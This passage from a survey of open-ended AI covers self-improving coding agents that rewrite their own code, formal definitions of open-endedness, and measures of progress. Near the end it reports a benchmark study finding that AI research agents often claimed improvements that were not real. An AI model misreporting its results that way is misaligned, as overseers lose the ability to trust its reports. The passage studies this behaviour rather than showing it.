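Always continuing from the best agent, which is pure exploitation, about doubled the starting scores but finished 10 points below the open archive on SWE-bench and 8 points below on Polyglot. The successful line of agents in the SWE-bench run shows how exploration can help. Two agents in that line scored lower than their parents, and the later agents that outperformed all earlier ones descended from them. A search that always continued from the best agent would have abandoned those two.

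The latest-agent version did much worse, and on Polyglot its best agent was no better than the first. This is weaker evidence that exploration helps, because this version also lacks exploitation. It cannot undo a harmful change unless the change breaks the agent completely.

The evidence is limited because the open archive and best-agent versions differ by only four tasks out of 50 on Polyglot, and the paper does not report how much the ablation results vary between runs. The full system's Polyglot result is fairly stable, averaging 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, which makes repeated comparisons slow.

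### Editing the procedure for improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on coding skill helping an agent both score well on the benchmark and rewrite itself. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not necessarily become better at changing its own code. The instructions for turning test results into a suggested improvement are also fixed, and people wrote them specifically for coding.

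*Hyperagents* removes this restriction by putting two agents into one editable program. A task agent attempts the tasks, and a meta agent can change both the task agent and itself. The paper tested this on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and on writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. In training, the reward functions had to make the robot walk forwards, but in the final test they had to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores from five runs of each method.

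| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| No archive, always the latest agent | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| First meta agent makes every change | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The full system did significantly better than both ablations, but its advantage over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. In the robot test, however, the full system almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, whereas the hand-adapted version often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

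The first agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the right format. The confidence interval for the version without an archive ran from 0 to 0.56, so at least one run without an archive also solved the format problem. The archive therefore seems to make progress more reliable, though it isn't always necessary. *Hyperagents* does not compare the open archive with always continuing from the best agent, so its ablations provide less evidence about exploration than those of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

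Another experiment tested whether the system had learned a general way to improve agents. Meta agents from the earlier runs had 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They could not change themselves during the test. Starting from the initial task agent, they raised the score from 0 to 0.62, whereas the initial meta agent typically made no progress. The meta agents from the earlier runs had added records of past performance and a memory of which changes had worked.

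This large early advantage mostly disappeared with time. When the whole system could keep changing itself for 200 rounds, it reached 0.64 with the experienced agents and 0.61 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Better parents or better use of the archive

An agent's task score does not measure how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore chooses each parent by the combined results of that agent and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the original Gödel-machine ideal.

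Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the rule. For each agent, the system adds up the successes $n_s$ and failures $n_f$ across the agent and its descendants, then draws a random number from

$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s),\; \kappa(1+n_f)\big),$$

and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. The draws centre on the group's success rate and vary less as results accumulate, so the system still sometimes tries groups it knows little about. A larger $\kappa$ makes the draws less random.

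Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solved 20 of 60, while agent B solved 8 of 20 and its descendants solved 39 of 60. A has the better individual score, 60% against 40%. But including descendants, the success rates are 40% for A and 59% for B, so the system will usually choose B.

Liu and colleagues argue that choosing better parents is only part of the problem, because earlier systems base each change on one agent's attempt at one task. Their system also compares an agent's attempts at different tasks, and attempts by agents from different lines at the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of an agent, one of which is faulty. Changing one of the five at random has a 20% chance of targeting the fault. If a second task also fails and shares only two of those parts, choosing between those two raises the chance to 50%, provided both failures have the same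 cause. With a 35-billion-parameter model, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%.

Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, go further by using records from every agent tested, including those that cannot become parents. In one run of an earlier method, the agents together solved nine more of the 60 tasks than the best agent did. Some of this gap is luck, because more attempts at a task make at least one success more likely, as with pass@k.

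The method summarises how all the agents handled a task before suggesting a change. On one SWE-bench task, 10 of 17 attempts ended without changing the code, and giving agents more retries had not consistently helped. The method identified that an agent could finish without checking whether it had produced a solution, and added that check.

Yan and colleagues compared this with Group-Evolving Agents, which shares records only among the selected parents. Both methods chose parents in the same way and used the same language models. The new method scored 72.1% on SWE-bench and 96.7% on Polyglot, improvements of 3.2 and 5.9 percentage points. On each benchmark, the best score during the search was higher in its weakest run than in the other method's strongest run, though there were only two or three runs of each method. An archive can therefore be useful as evidence about what works, as well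 as a source of parents.

### What is open-ended and what is fixed

*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems by whether the agents, their environment or the rules of evolution can change. This classification also shows which parts of these systems are open-ended.

| System | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OMNI-EPIC | Tasks, scenes, rewards and policies | Simulator, robot and judge |
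| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Language model, benchmark, instructions for improvement and choice of parents |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its procedure for improvement | Language model, benchmarks and choice of parents |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive can keep growing, and its agents can in principle become any Python program, but the benchmark strongly affects which agents have descendants. An agent that developed an interesting ability unrelated to the benchmark would gain no advantage from it. *Hyperagents* reports early experiments in which the system also changes how it chooses parents, but the tasks and their scoring stay fixed.

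A fixed benchmark also eventually stops being informative. At 96.7% on Polyglot, an agent fails only about seven of the 225 tasks, so it is hard to tell a better agent from a luckier one. The papers on the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents suggest generating new tasks as the agents improve, as OMNI-EPIC does. The system would then need to decide which new tasks are worthwhile, and the Picbreeder experiments suggest that a language model cannot yet do this reliably on its own.

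## Formal definitions of open-endedness

A system's archive can keep growing with items that differ only trivially, so growth alone doesn't make the system open-ended. Researchers therefore need a definition of open-endedness precise enough to test. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) calls defining and measuring open-endedness a major goal of artificial-life research.

### Conditions for open-ended evolution

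Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that any evolving system would have to meet, whether on Earth or in a computer:

1. Individuals can reproduce only if they meet a *minimal criterion*, which must be demanding enough to exclude trivial behaviour.
2. New individuals create new ways of meeting the criterion, as trees did for giraffes.
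3. Individuals decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The way the system represents individuals puts no limit on their size or complexity.

On Earth, the minimal criterion is to develop a working reproductive system. The list of conditions does not include a fitness score, because ranking individuals could eliminate stepping stones. The first individual must meet the criterion, or nothing could reproduce.

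They tested the second condition in Chromaria, a simulated world where coloured creatures look for a place to settle. A creature can reproduce only if its colours roughly match those of the place it chooses. At first only the world's coloured border offers suitable places, but creatures that have settled stay visible, so others can settle on them. In the control runs, creatures could not see one another, so no new places appeared. They ran each version five times in each of two worlds. In one world, the variance of the creatures' paths after 50,000 reproductions averaged 1,273 in the full version and 380 in the control. In the other, the averages were 1,579 in the full version and 625 in the control.

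This is good evidence that the second condition increased variety in Chromaria. It doesn't show that the full version would never stagnate, or that every other world needs the same condition. Soros and Stanley also leave open whether the four conditions are sufficient, so the list can be used to rule out a system but not to establish that one is open-ended.

### New to an observer

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines a process as open-ended from an observer's perspective if, after any time $t$, the process will at some later time produce something new to that observer. The observer can be a person or a program that measures novelty. A process that cycles forever through a finite set of behaviours is not open-ended, because the definition requires infinitely many distinct ones.

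The definition requires little else, so an agent whose goals are to count to 1, then 2, then 3 passes if the observer treats each number as new. A robot that aims for half, then three-quarters, then seven-eighths of its top speed also passes. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are trivial and suggest a more demanding observer or a process that also keeps generating new kinds of goals. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes a stricter criterion, syntactic open-endedness, which requires novelty to keep exceeding what a fixed, finite description can generate. Counting fails this test because one short rule generates every number.

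No finite experiment can confirm that novelty will continue forever. Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting the number of new goals over time and extrapolating the curve, but this can mislead. Judging by its curve, for example, POET's novelty would have looked endless until the system ran out of new solvable courses. Sigaud and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition does not require the agent to get better at anything.

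### Novel and learnable

The definition by Hughes and colleagues also requires that the observer can learn from what the system produces. A system produces a sequence of artefacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$. An observer who has seen the first $t$ of them uses a statistical model to predict a later one, $X_T$, and the loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures the prediction error. The observer must choose the loss function without knowing the system, and this choice determines which features of an artefact count as interesting.

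The system is *novel* if, for an observer who stops learning at time $t$, there is always a less predictable artefact still to come:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the history always makes a given later artefact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

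The system is open-ended for that observer if both hold.

A random walk illustrates the inequalities. Suppose a counter moves up or down by 1 after each flip of a fair coin. The observer's best prediction of any later position is the last position seen, and the expected squared error is the number of steps in between, $T-t$.

| Positions seen | Error for position 20 | Error for position 30 | Error for position 100 |
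|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 | 85 |

The error increases along each row, so the walk is novel, and decreases down each column, so it is learnable. The random walk is therefore open-ended for this observer, although it involves no invention. To avoid this result, the observer would need a loss function that ignores the counter's position, so choosing the loss involves much of the judgement about what is worthwhile.

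Learnability is also very strict. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads another laboratory's papers in order. If even one paper did not help the student predict the later ones, the inequality would fail. They suggest a weaker version in which more history is unlikely to make a prediction worse. *ROTATE* (2025), which trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, uses the original inequalities to describe its method as open-ended.

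### Observers and time horizons

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but could not learn from any of them. An engineering student would find them both new and learnable. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them all but find none new.

How long someone can keep learning also depends on their memory. A person reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles may keep learning until they start to forget the earlier ones. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder to follow, so a longer reading history no longer helps.

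For practical use, Hughes and colleagues add a time horizon $\tau$. A system is *finitely* open-ended if it meets the requirements for $t$ and $T$ below $\tau$, and *infinitely* open-ended if it meets them however large $\tau$ is. Read literally, the finite version needs an exception for the last artefact before the horizon, because it considers no later artefact that could be more surprising.

### Noise, channels, AlphaGo and AdA

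Random static on a television is learnable but not novel. The same is true of a fair coin, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the observer predicts the average of the first $t$ flips, the expected squared error is $0.25 + 0.25/t$. It falls from 0.5 after one flip to 0.2525 after 100, so a longer history improves the prediction. But the error does not depend on $T$, so after 100 flips, flip 1,000 is no harder to predict than flip 101. Hughes and colleagues say that static loses its novelty once the observer has learned its distribution, but by their inequality it is never novel.

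If someone regularly switches the television to a random channel, earlier channels don't help predict the next one, however long the observer watches, so the sequence isn't learnable. Hughes and colleagues allow that each switch may be novel, but this is doubtful under the strict inequality, because a channel ten switches away is no harder to predict than one two switches away.

For AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the artefacts are the successive policies it produced in training. Hughes and colleagues consider them novel to expert players because they win with moves that professionals would rarely choose, and learnable because people play better after studying them. This is a reasonable interpretation of how experts responded, but it is not based on measured prediction errors. The result also depends on the observer. Someone who already knew perfect play, and predicted only how each policy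 would score against it, would never be surprised. An average player would eventually find the policies' play too unusual to learn from.

AdA, the agent trained on XLand's generated tasks, meets the definition for a limited time. Its artefacts are saved copies of the agent, and a human observer tries to predict what each can do. New abilities keep appearing, and because the training favours tasks the agent is ready to learn, earlier abilities give some indication of later ones. Hughes and colleagues call AdA finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about one month of training, because novelty starts to level off after that.

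### Whether superhuman intelligence must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. By definition, a superhuman intelligence does a wide range of tasks better than any human. People and societies keep inventing things and accumulating knowledge, so the system must be able to do this too.

The conclusion follows only if endless invention is one of the tasks. A system could outperform everyone at medical diagnosis, translation and legal work without proposing a new theory. If the definition instead covers everything people do, it includes invention, but then the conclusion is already part of the definition.

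A more serious difficulty is that the definition depends on the observer. As Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, if a system's discoveries became too hard for people to follow, it would no longer be learnable for them, and so no longer open-ended. It would still be superhuman, so superhuman intelligence doesn't imply open-endedness for human observers. The system might remain open-ended for a more capable observer, including itself. The argument for keeping people able to learn from such a system is that it would otherwise be neither safe nor useful. This is a reason to build it that way, but it doesn't prove that a superhuman system must be open-ended for people.

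Their doubts about fixed datasets are practical. They concede that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, since any superhuman system will have learned from a finite amount of data. But they think nobody could collect it efficiently in advance, because inventing requires constant adaptation to what has already been made and people seldom record the full process of discovery. This is a plausible prediction about the fastest route to such a system, but it does not rule out other routes.

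### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues concluded that foundation models, such as large language models, were not open-ended. They reasoned that an ideal observer who had fully modelled a fixed training set would not keep finding anything new in the output, just as with static. They accepted that a broad enough model may look open-ended to a person with limited memory.

The assumption that language models learn from a fixed dataset is less accurate now than it was then. Developers also train them by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and use fixed models as parts of systems that change, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places self-evolving agents and models with memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

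The 2024 argument still applies to a model that receives no new data or input, but not to these larger systems. Hughes and colleagues had already noted that retraining and new context could both undermine the argument. Continued change is not enough for open-endedness, however, because a system can keep training and still level off, as AdA did.

### Useful information instead of novelty

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without becoming more capable. In the random walk, for example, if the counter is a policy parameter that doesn't affect reward, an observer can find the changing policies novel and learnable while the agent's performance stays the same.

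Their alternative measures how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward. Let $\theta$ stand for everything unknown about a bandit, such as the average payment of each arm, and let $\bar r_\theta(A)$ be the average reward for action $A$. The *bit-equivalent* of an expected reward $\rho$ is

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)] \ge \rho} I(\theta; A),$$

the smallest mutual information between the environment and the action among all ways of choosing actions that earn at least $\rho$ on average. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

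Suppose one of ten arms pays 1 and the others pay nothing, and each arm is equally likely to be the good one.

| Expected reward | Bit-equivalent (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (random choice) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 |
| 1.0 | log 10 = 2.30 |

The definition then averages the bit-equivalents of the expected rewards $\rho_t$ that an agent earns over its first $T$ steps:

$$\bar B_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} B_{\rho_t}.$$

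An environment is open-ended if some agent can make $\bar B_T$ grow at least in proportion to $T$. A ten-armed bandit is not open-ended, whatever rewards its arms give, because a choice among ten options can carry at most log 10, or about 2.3 nats, of information. $\bar B_T$ cannot exceed this limit however long the agent learns.

### Why classical bandits fail

Zhu and Van Roy prove that several standard bandits are not open-ended.

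| Bandit | Reason it fails |
|---|---|
| $K$ arms | The bit-equivalent is at most $\log K$ |
| Reward is a weighted sum of $d$ unknown numbers, plus normally distributed noise | The information an agent can gather grows only like $d \log T$ |
| Smooth reward over a continuous range of actions (a Gaussian process under standard assumptions) | The information gathered grows more slowly than $T$ |
| Infinitely many arms with independent payments from the same distribution | The average bit-equivalent is at most $\log T$ |

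An agent cannot use more information than it has gathered, so a bandit fails the definition if the agent gathers information slowly. It can also fail when the agent gathers information quickly. For example, if an arm always gives the same unknown reward between 0 and 1, a single pull reveals that reward to infinitely many decimal places, which in theory is an infinite amount of information. But with ten arms, the agent needs only 2.3 nats to choose the best one.

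The bandit with infinitely many arms fails the linear growth requirement because the untried arms are interchangeable. After $T$ pulls, the agent has tried at most $T$ arms, and identifying the best of them takes at most $\log T$ nats, which is only 13.8 nats after a million pulls. If the arms' average rewards follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, an agent can keep finding better arms forever, but more and more slowly. The choice to require linear growth therefore excludes some environments where improvement never ends.

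### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that satisfies the definition. The agent has infinitely many switches and can turn on any finite number of them at each step. Each switch that is on changes the reward by a fixed but unknown amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of the switches raise the reward, but an untested one lowers it by 1 on average. The agent sees only the total reward, with some noise.

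An agent that knew the values of 100 switches and turned on only the good ones would earn 8.3 on average. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information, so earning 8.3 requires at least 16.7 nats. It requires at most about 44 nats, which is the information needed to know which of the 100 switches are good. Each additional switch is independent of the others, so the agent always has something useful left to learn.

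*Thompson sampling*, a standard bandit algorithm, fails here. It keeps a probability distribution over the unknown values, draws one set of values from it, and acts as if they were correct. For each untested switch, the sampled value is positive about 16% of the time. With infinitely many switches, the algorithm would turn on infinitely many, which the rules do not allow. Restricting it to the first $M$ switches makes its choice valid, but if 1,000 of them are untested, it turns on about 159 of those and loses about 159 on average. The expected reward falls towards minus infinity as $M$ grows.

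Keeping $M$ small and fixed avoids such losses but limits how much can be learned. Because $M$ switches have $2^M$ combinations, the bit-equivalent is at most $M \log 2$, or about 69 nats for 100 switches.

Zhu and Van Roy's *truncated Thompson sampling* expands the set of switches gradually:

1. Divide time into periods, each twice as long as the one before.
2. In a period of $n$ steps, consider only the first $\alpha n$ switches, rounded down but always at least one, where $\alpha$ is a small constant.
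3. Run ordinary Thompson sampling on those switches, keeping what earlier periods revealed about them.

If $\alpha$ were 0.1, periods of 64, 128 and 256 steps would use 6, 12 and 25 switches. The agent has time to learn which switches are good before it considers more. Its reward per step and average bit-equivalent therefore grow linearly with time, which is the fastest growth rate any algorithm can achieve. The proof requires a much smaller $\alpha$, with fewer than one switch per 18,000 steps, so it shows that the method eventually works but not that it works quickly.

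An environment can be open-ended even if its rewards are bounded. In a variant that squeezes the reward between 0 and 1, getting closer to 1 takes more and more information. The proven minimum rises by 4.6 nats when the reward goes from 0.99 to 0.999, and by another 4.6 nats from 0.999 to 0.9999. An agent can therefore achieve open-ended learning while its gains in reward become negligible.

The insatiable bandit is also monotonous, since every new switch poses the same problem as the last. An agent that meets Zhu and Van Roy's definition keeps acquiring useful information, but a person might not find the results interesting. The definition covers only bandits, so it does not yet apply to environments where actions affect later situations. Their algorithm also needs a designer to specify the sequence of things to learn.

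### Comparing the definitions

| Definition | Who or what judges | Is reward needed? | Where researchers can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soros and Stanley | The rules of the world | No, only a pass-or-fail criterion | Evolving populations |
| Sigaud and colleagues | An observer's idea of what is new | No | Any process, but only by extrapolation |
| Hughes and colleagues | An observer's prediction errors | No | Any sequence of artefacts that the observer can predict and score |
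| Zhu and Van Roy | Information needed for reward | Yes | Bandits with a known probability distribution over possible environments |

Researchers can still test a definition that depends on an observer. Once the observer and the loss are fixed, they can measure whether the prediction errors rise and fall as required by Hughes and colleagues, who suggest using people, language models or a continually trained predictor as observers. Zhu and Van Roy's definition needs no observer, but someone must choose the reward, and that choice determines which information counts as useful.

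### Whether to quantify open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues present their definition as contrary to the view of Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, and maintain that quantifying open-endedness is both possible and important. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, attribute a milder position to Stepney and Hickinbotham. According to their summary, the two studied Stringmol, an artificial chemistry with an arms race against parasites, using general measures first and then devising specific ones for some of the innovations that appeared. Stepney and Hickinbotham argue that any study of open-endedness will need both kinds of measure.

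A measure chosen in advance may not register a new kind of behaviour. A count of colours in Chromaria, for example, would miss a creature that found a new way to move. In *Modelling and measuring open-endedness* (2021), Stepney applied a simple model of open-endedness to itself, expanding the concept to show how vast it is. If the concept can keep expanding like this, no fixed list of measures will be complete.

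Researchers can use an imperfect measure of open-endedness to detect when a system has stopped producing anything new, as they did with POET. The argument behind OMNI, that a search will exploit any formula for interestingness, is a good reason not to train a system on such a formula, but it does not show that researchers should avoid quantifying open-endedness altogether.

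## Measuring progress when there is no fixed objective

Comparing two open-ended systems, or telling whether a change to one of them helped, requires a numerical measure of progress. But if developers train a system to raise that number, it becomes a fixed objective, and training no longer rewards exploration once the number stops rising. Wang and colleagues also point out that open-ended systems have no expected outcome against which to measure progress.

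A measure can still be useful if it only describes what a system has done and is not used in its training. Each existing measure captures one aspect of progress and can rise even when nothing worthwhile is happening.

### Counting what is new

For Enhanced POET, the later version of the obstacle-course generator, Wang and colleagues proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the agents the run has produced so far, including retired ones, and the system eventually solves it. The count therefore excludes courses that pose no new challenge because existing agents can already handle them, as well as courses that no agent ever solves.

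Suppose the limits are 50 and 300 points, as in the original POET. A course on which the best existing agent scores 310 is too easy and never counts, while one on which it scores 140 counts once some agent has solved it. The original POET levelled off on this measure, while Enhanced POET kept rising.

ANNECS counts courses without measuring how big a step each one is. A generator that raises its stumps by one centimetre at a time can reach a higher count than one that raises them by ten, although both end at the same height. The count also depends on the score limits. If a course is too easy only when an existing agent scores above 300, but counts as solved at 230, a course on which an existing agent scores 250 can add to the count without any agent learning anything. A flat curve can mean either that the generator has run out of new courses or that the agents have stopped learning to solve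 them. Courses from the end of a run may go uncounted because the agents had no time to solve them.

Artificial-life researchers instead measure the persistence of components such as species or genes. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* applies Mark Bedau's statistics to Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem. These statistics track the number of species (diversity), how much activity they have accumulated on average, and how many have newly become active enough to matter.

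A species can become common by luck, so the method runs a *neutral shadow model*, which has no selection, alongside the real one. Whenever the real populations change, the shadow populations receive the same changes, shuffled at random among the species. A species gains activity only while its population exceeds its shadow's. The threshold for counting a species as newly active is the point where the activity distributions of the two models cross. In Ecolab this was 50 individuals, whereas other Ecolab studies had used an arbitrary threshold of 10. Between 10 and 50 the two distributions were nearly equal, so the lower threshold would have counted many species whose numbers were due to chance.

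A simple activity count can give a high score to a system that never changes. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), which studies evolving patterns in a continuous cellular automaton, compares two versions of an activity statistic. The count-based version adds a component's total mass at every time step. A population of 100 identical creatures that never changes therefore accumulates 100,000 units of activity in 1,000 steps. The non-neutral version adds activity only when a component's share of the population grows, so the same population scores zero.

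Both versions require someone to decide beforehand what counts as a component. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) adds that classifying a system as open-ended doesn't explain how it became so.

### The variety of a collection

Coverage and the QD-score describe an archive, but they need a grid of behaviours or something similar. The *Vendi score* needs only a rule for how similar two items are. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, base it on the way ecologists count species. A forest with two equally common species has an effective number of species of 2. If one species makes up 90% of the trees, the effective number is only 1.4, because the other hardly contributes.

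To extend this to items without species labels, they put the similarity of every pair into a table $K$, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1. When the items fall into groups that are identical inside and completely different from one another, the nonzero eigenvalues are just the groups' shares of the collection. Take four items that form two identical pairs:

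$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $K/4$ are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, so the score is 2, as it should be for a collection of two different things.

The answer depends on the similarity rule, which the user chooses. Suppose the four items are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square.

| Two pictures count as similar if they share | Vendi score |
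|---|---|
| Shape | 2.0 |
| Colour | 2.0 |
| Shape or colour, with half a point for each | 2.8 |
| Both shape and colour, with no partial credit | 4.0 |

The Vendi score measures the diversity of a collection using the similarities between its items. If two pictures get half a point of similarity for sharing a shape and half a point for sharing a colour, a collection of two red circles and two blue squares scores 2.0. A collection of a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square scores 2.8. Average dissimilarity, a common alternative, is the same for both collections. The Vendi score differs because it takes account of whether shape and colour vary independently.

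The score does not measure quality, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a separate measure that does. A thousand images of random static could score close to 1,000 if similarity is judged by comparing pixels. The score also cannot exceed the number of items, so scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable. It ignores the order in which items appeared, so a system that keeps repeating the same 50 behaviours scores as high in a later hour as in the first.

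*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) groups the Vendi score with other measures that estimate an effective number of distinct items. The general method for calculating the score takes time proportional to the cube of the number of items, so doubling the size of an archive multiplies the work by about eight. A much faster method works when each item is described by a short list of numbers. *VendiRL* (2025) applies the score to skills in reinforcement learning, where the choice of similarity measure determines whether two walks to different places count as one skill or two.

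Few studies check whether diversity measures are accurate. In *Generation Space Size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) built 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt clearly allows more answers than the other. For example, "Write an email" allows more than "Write an email to Dan". They sampled ten answers to each prompt from five language models of up to eight billion parameters, and tested whether eight measures, not including the Vendi score, rated the broader prompt higher.

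The best measure for each model was right on 60% to 75% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Perplexity, a standard measure of a model's uncertainty, was right on only 40% for one model. Some of these errors may come from the models rather than the measures. If a model writes the same email whenever a prompt leaves it free to choose, a measure that shows little variety is correct about the output. Still, a small difference in a diversity score is weak evidence that one system is more varied than another.

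### Held-out tasks and a moving yardstick

Another approach tests agents on tasks they have not trained on. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues needed such a test for XLand, DeepMind's world of generated games, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. An agent earns one point for each time step its goal is satisfied, up to 900. The best possible score varies greatly between tasks, so a plain average mostly reflects the tasks with large scores.

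Suppose the best possible score is 800 on an easy task and 20 on a hard one. Agent A scores 800 on the easy task and 0 on the hard one, and agent B scores 700 and 20. A has the higher average, 400 against 360, although it fails the hard task. As fractions of the best possible score, A has 1 and 0, and B has 0.88 and 1.

Dividing by the best score still leaves failures easy to miss, because an agent that fails 3% of tasks completely loses at most three points from its average. Judging agents by their worst task is no better, because every agent scores zero if a single task is impossible.

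Stooke and colleagues therefore compare agents by their normalised scores at every percentile from 0 to 50. They count one agent as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more. The invented scores below cover three of the percentiles.

| Agent | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
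| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

B is better than A. C is much stronger than either on difficult tasks but weaker at the median, so the method doesn't rank it against them. Because the method leaves out percentiles above 50, an agent gets no credit for excelling at the half of the tasks it does best while failing the rest.

The best possible score on most XLand tasks is unknown, so the method estimates it from the best mixture of agents found so far. The estimate rises as stronger agents appear during training. Each generation therefore faces a harder standard than the last, which suits a system with no final target but means that scores from different generations can't be compared. The published results use 11,746 test tasks with a fixed set of other players.

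| Result on the test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because the standard comes from other trained agents, not from a perfect player. The improvement is large, but part of it comes from a change of reward. The first two generations trained with an exploration reward for reaching a goal and then undoing it, and the third quickly did better once it trained on the real reward.

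### Checking how an agent reached its result

A test score does not show whether an agent learned anything from its own experiments. This matters for systems that do research, because each supposed discovery becomes the basis for the next. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures the process instead, using only the log of what an agent wrote and did. It scored 119 existing runs on 12 tasks, in which agents trained small language models, designed chips or tried to beat a record for training speed.

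The method connects each claim to the actions that test it:

1. Code divides the log into steps, each with an action, its result and the agent's notes.
2. A language model reads five steps at a time and notes each belief, prediction and action, with an exact quotation. Code discards any note whose quotation does not appear in the step.
3. The model answers narrow questions, such as whether a certain check tests a certain claim. It answers each question three times, and the majority decides.
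4. Code links the claims to the actions. A claim starts as untested and becomes supported or contradicted only when an executed check returns a result.

Most scores are the number of opportunities the agent took divided by the number it had. In one run, 33 of 59 checks changed the standing of a claim, and the agent read and judged the results of 30 of 62 experiments. Its score for experiments is the average of these two fractions, 0.52. Empty hypotheses get no credit, because credit requires an action. An agent also can't protect its score by making no predictions, because every experiment it launches counts as an opportunity.

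The best-known result is about claimed improvements. True results are available for 460 experiments on two of the three benchmarks, the training-speed record and chip design. The table shows how many of these experiments beat the best earlier result in the same run.

| Agent's reading of the result | Training speed | Chip design |
|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
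| No verdict stated | 3% | 31% |

The finding that only 16–29% of claimed improvements are real therefore comes from these experiments, not from all 119 runs. It also uses a strict standard, because a design that improves on its immediate predecessor but not on the run's best counts as a false claim. The last row shows that in chip design, an experiment that the agent called an improvement was no more likely to be one than an experiment it did not comment on. In the speed task the agent's verdicts were informative, but 60% of follow-up experiments still built on improvements that were not real. Rerunning the same settings in that task changed the result by more than most changes to the settings did.

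Shi and colleagues also found that on nine of ten tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. The length of the run made no difference. This fits the case for continued exploration, but they chose this statistic because it separated good runs from bad ones most strongly. When the same model attempted a task twice, the better attempt tested more new ideas in its second half in 11 of 16 pairs, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

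The method can judge only reasoning that the agent writes down. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 for experiments on the model-training tasks, while the other models scored between 0.29 and 0.51. Shi and colleagues attribute such low scores to records that omit the model's reasoning, so the score does not show that its experiments were worse. Despite its name, the benchmark also doesn't measure whether the work is new or interesting, so an agent that carefully rediscovers textbook results could get excellent scores.

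### How far judges agree

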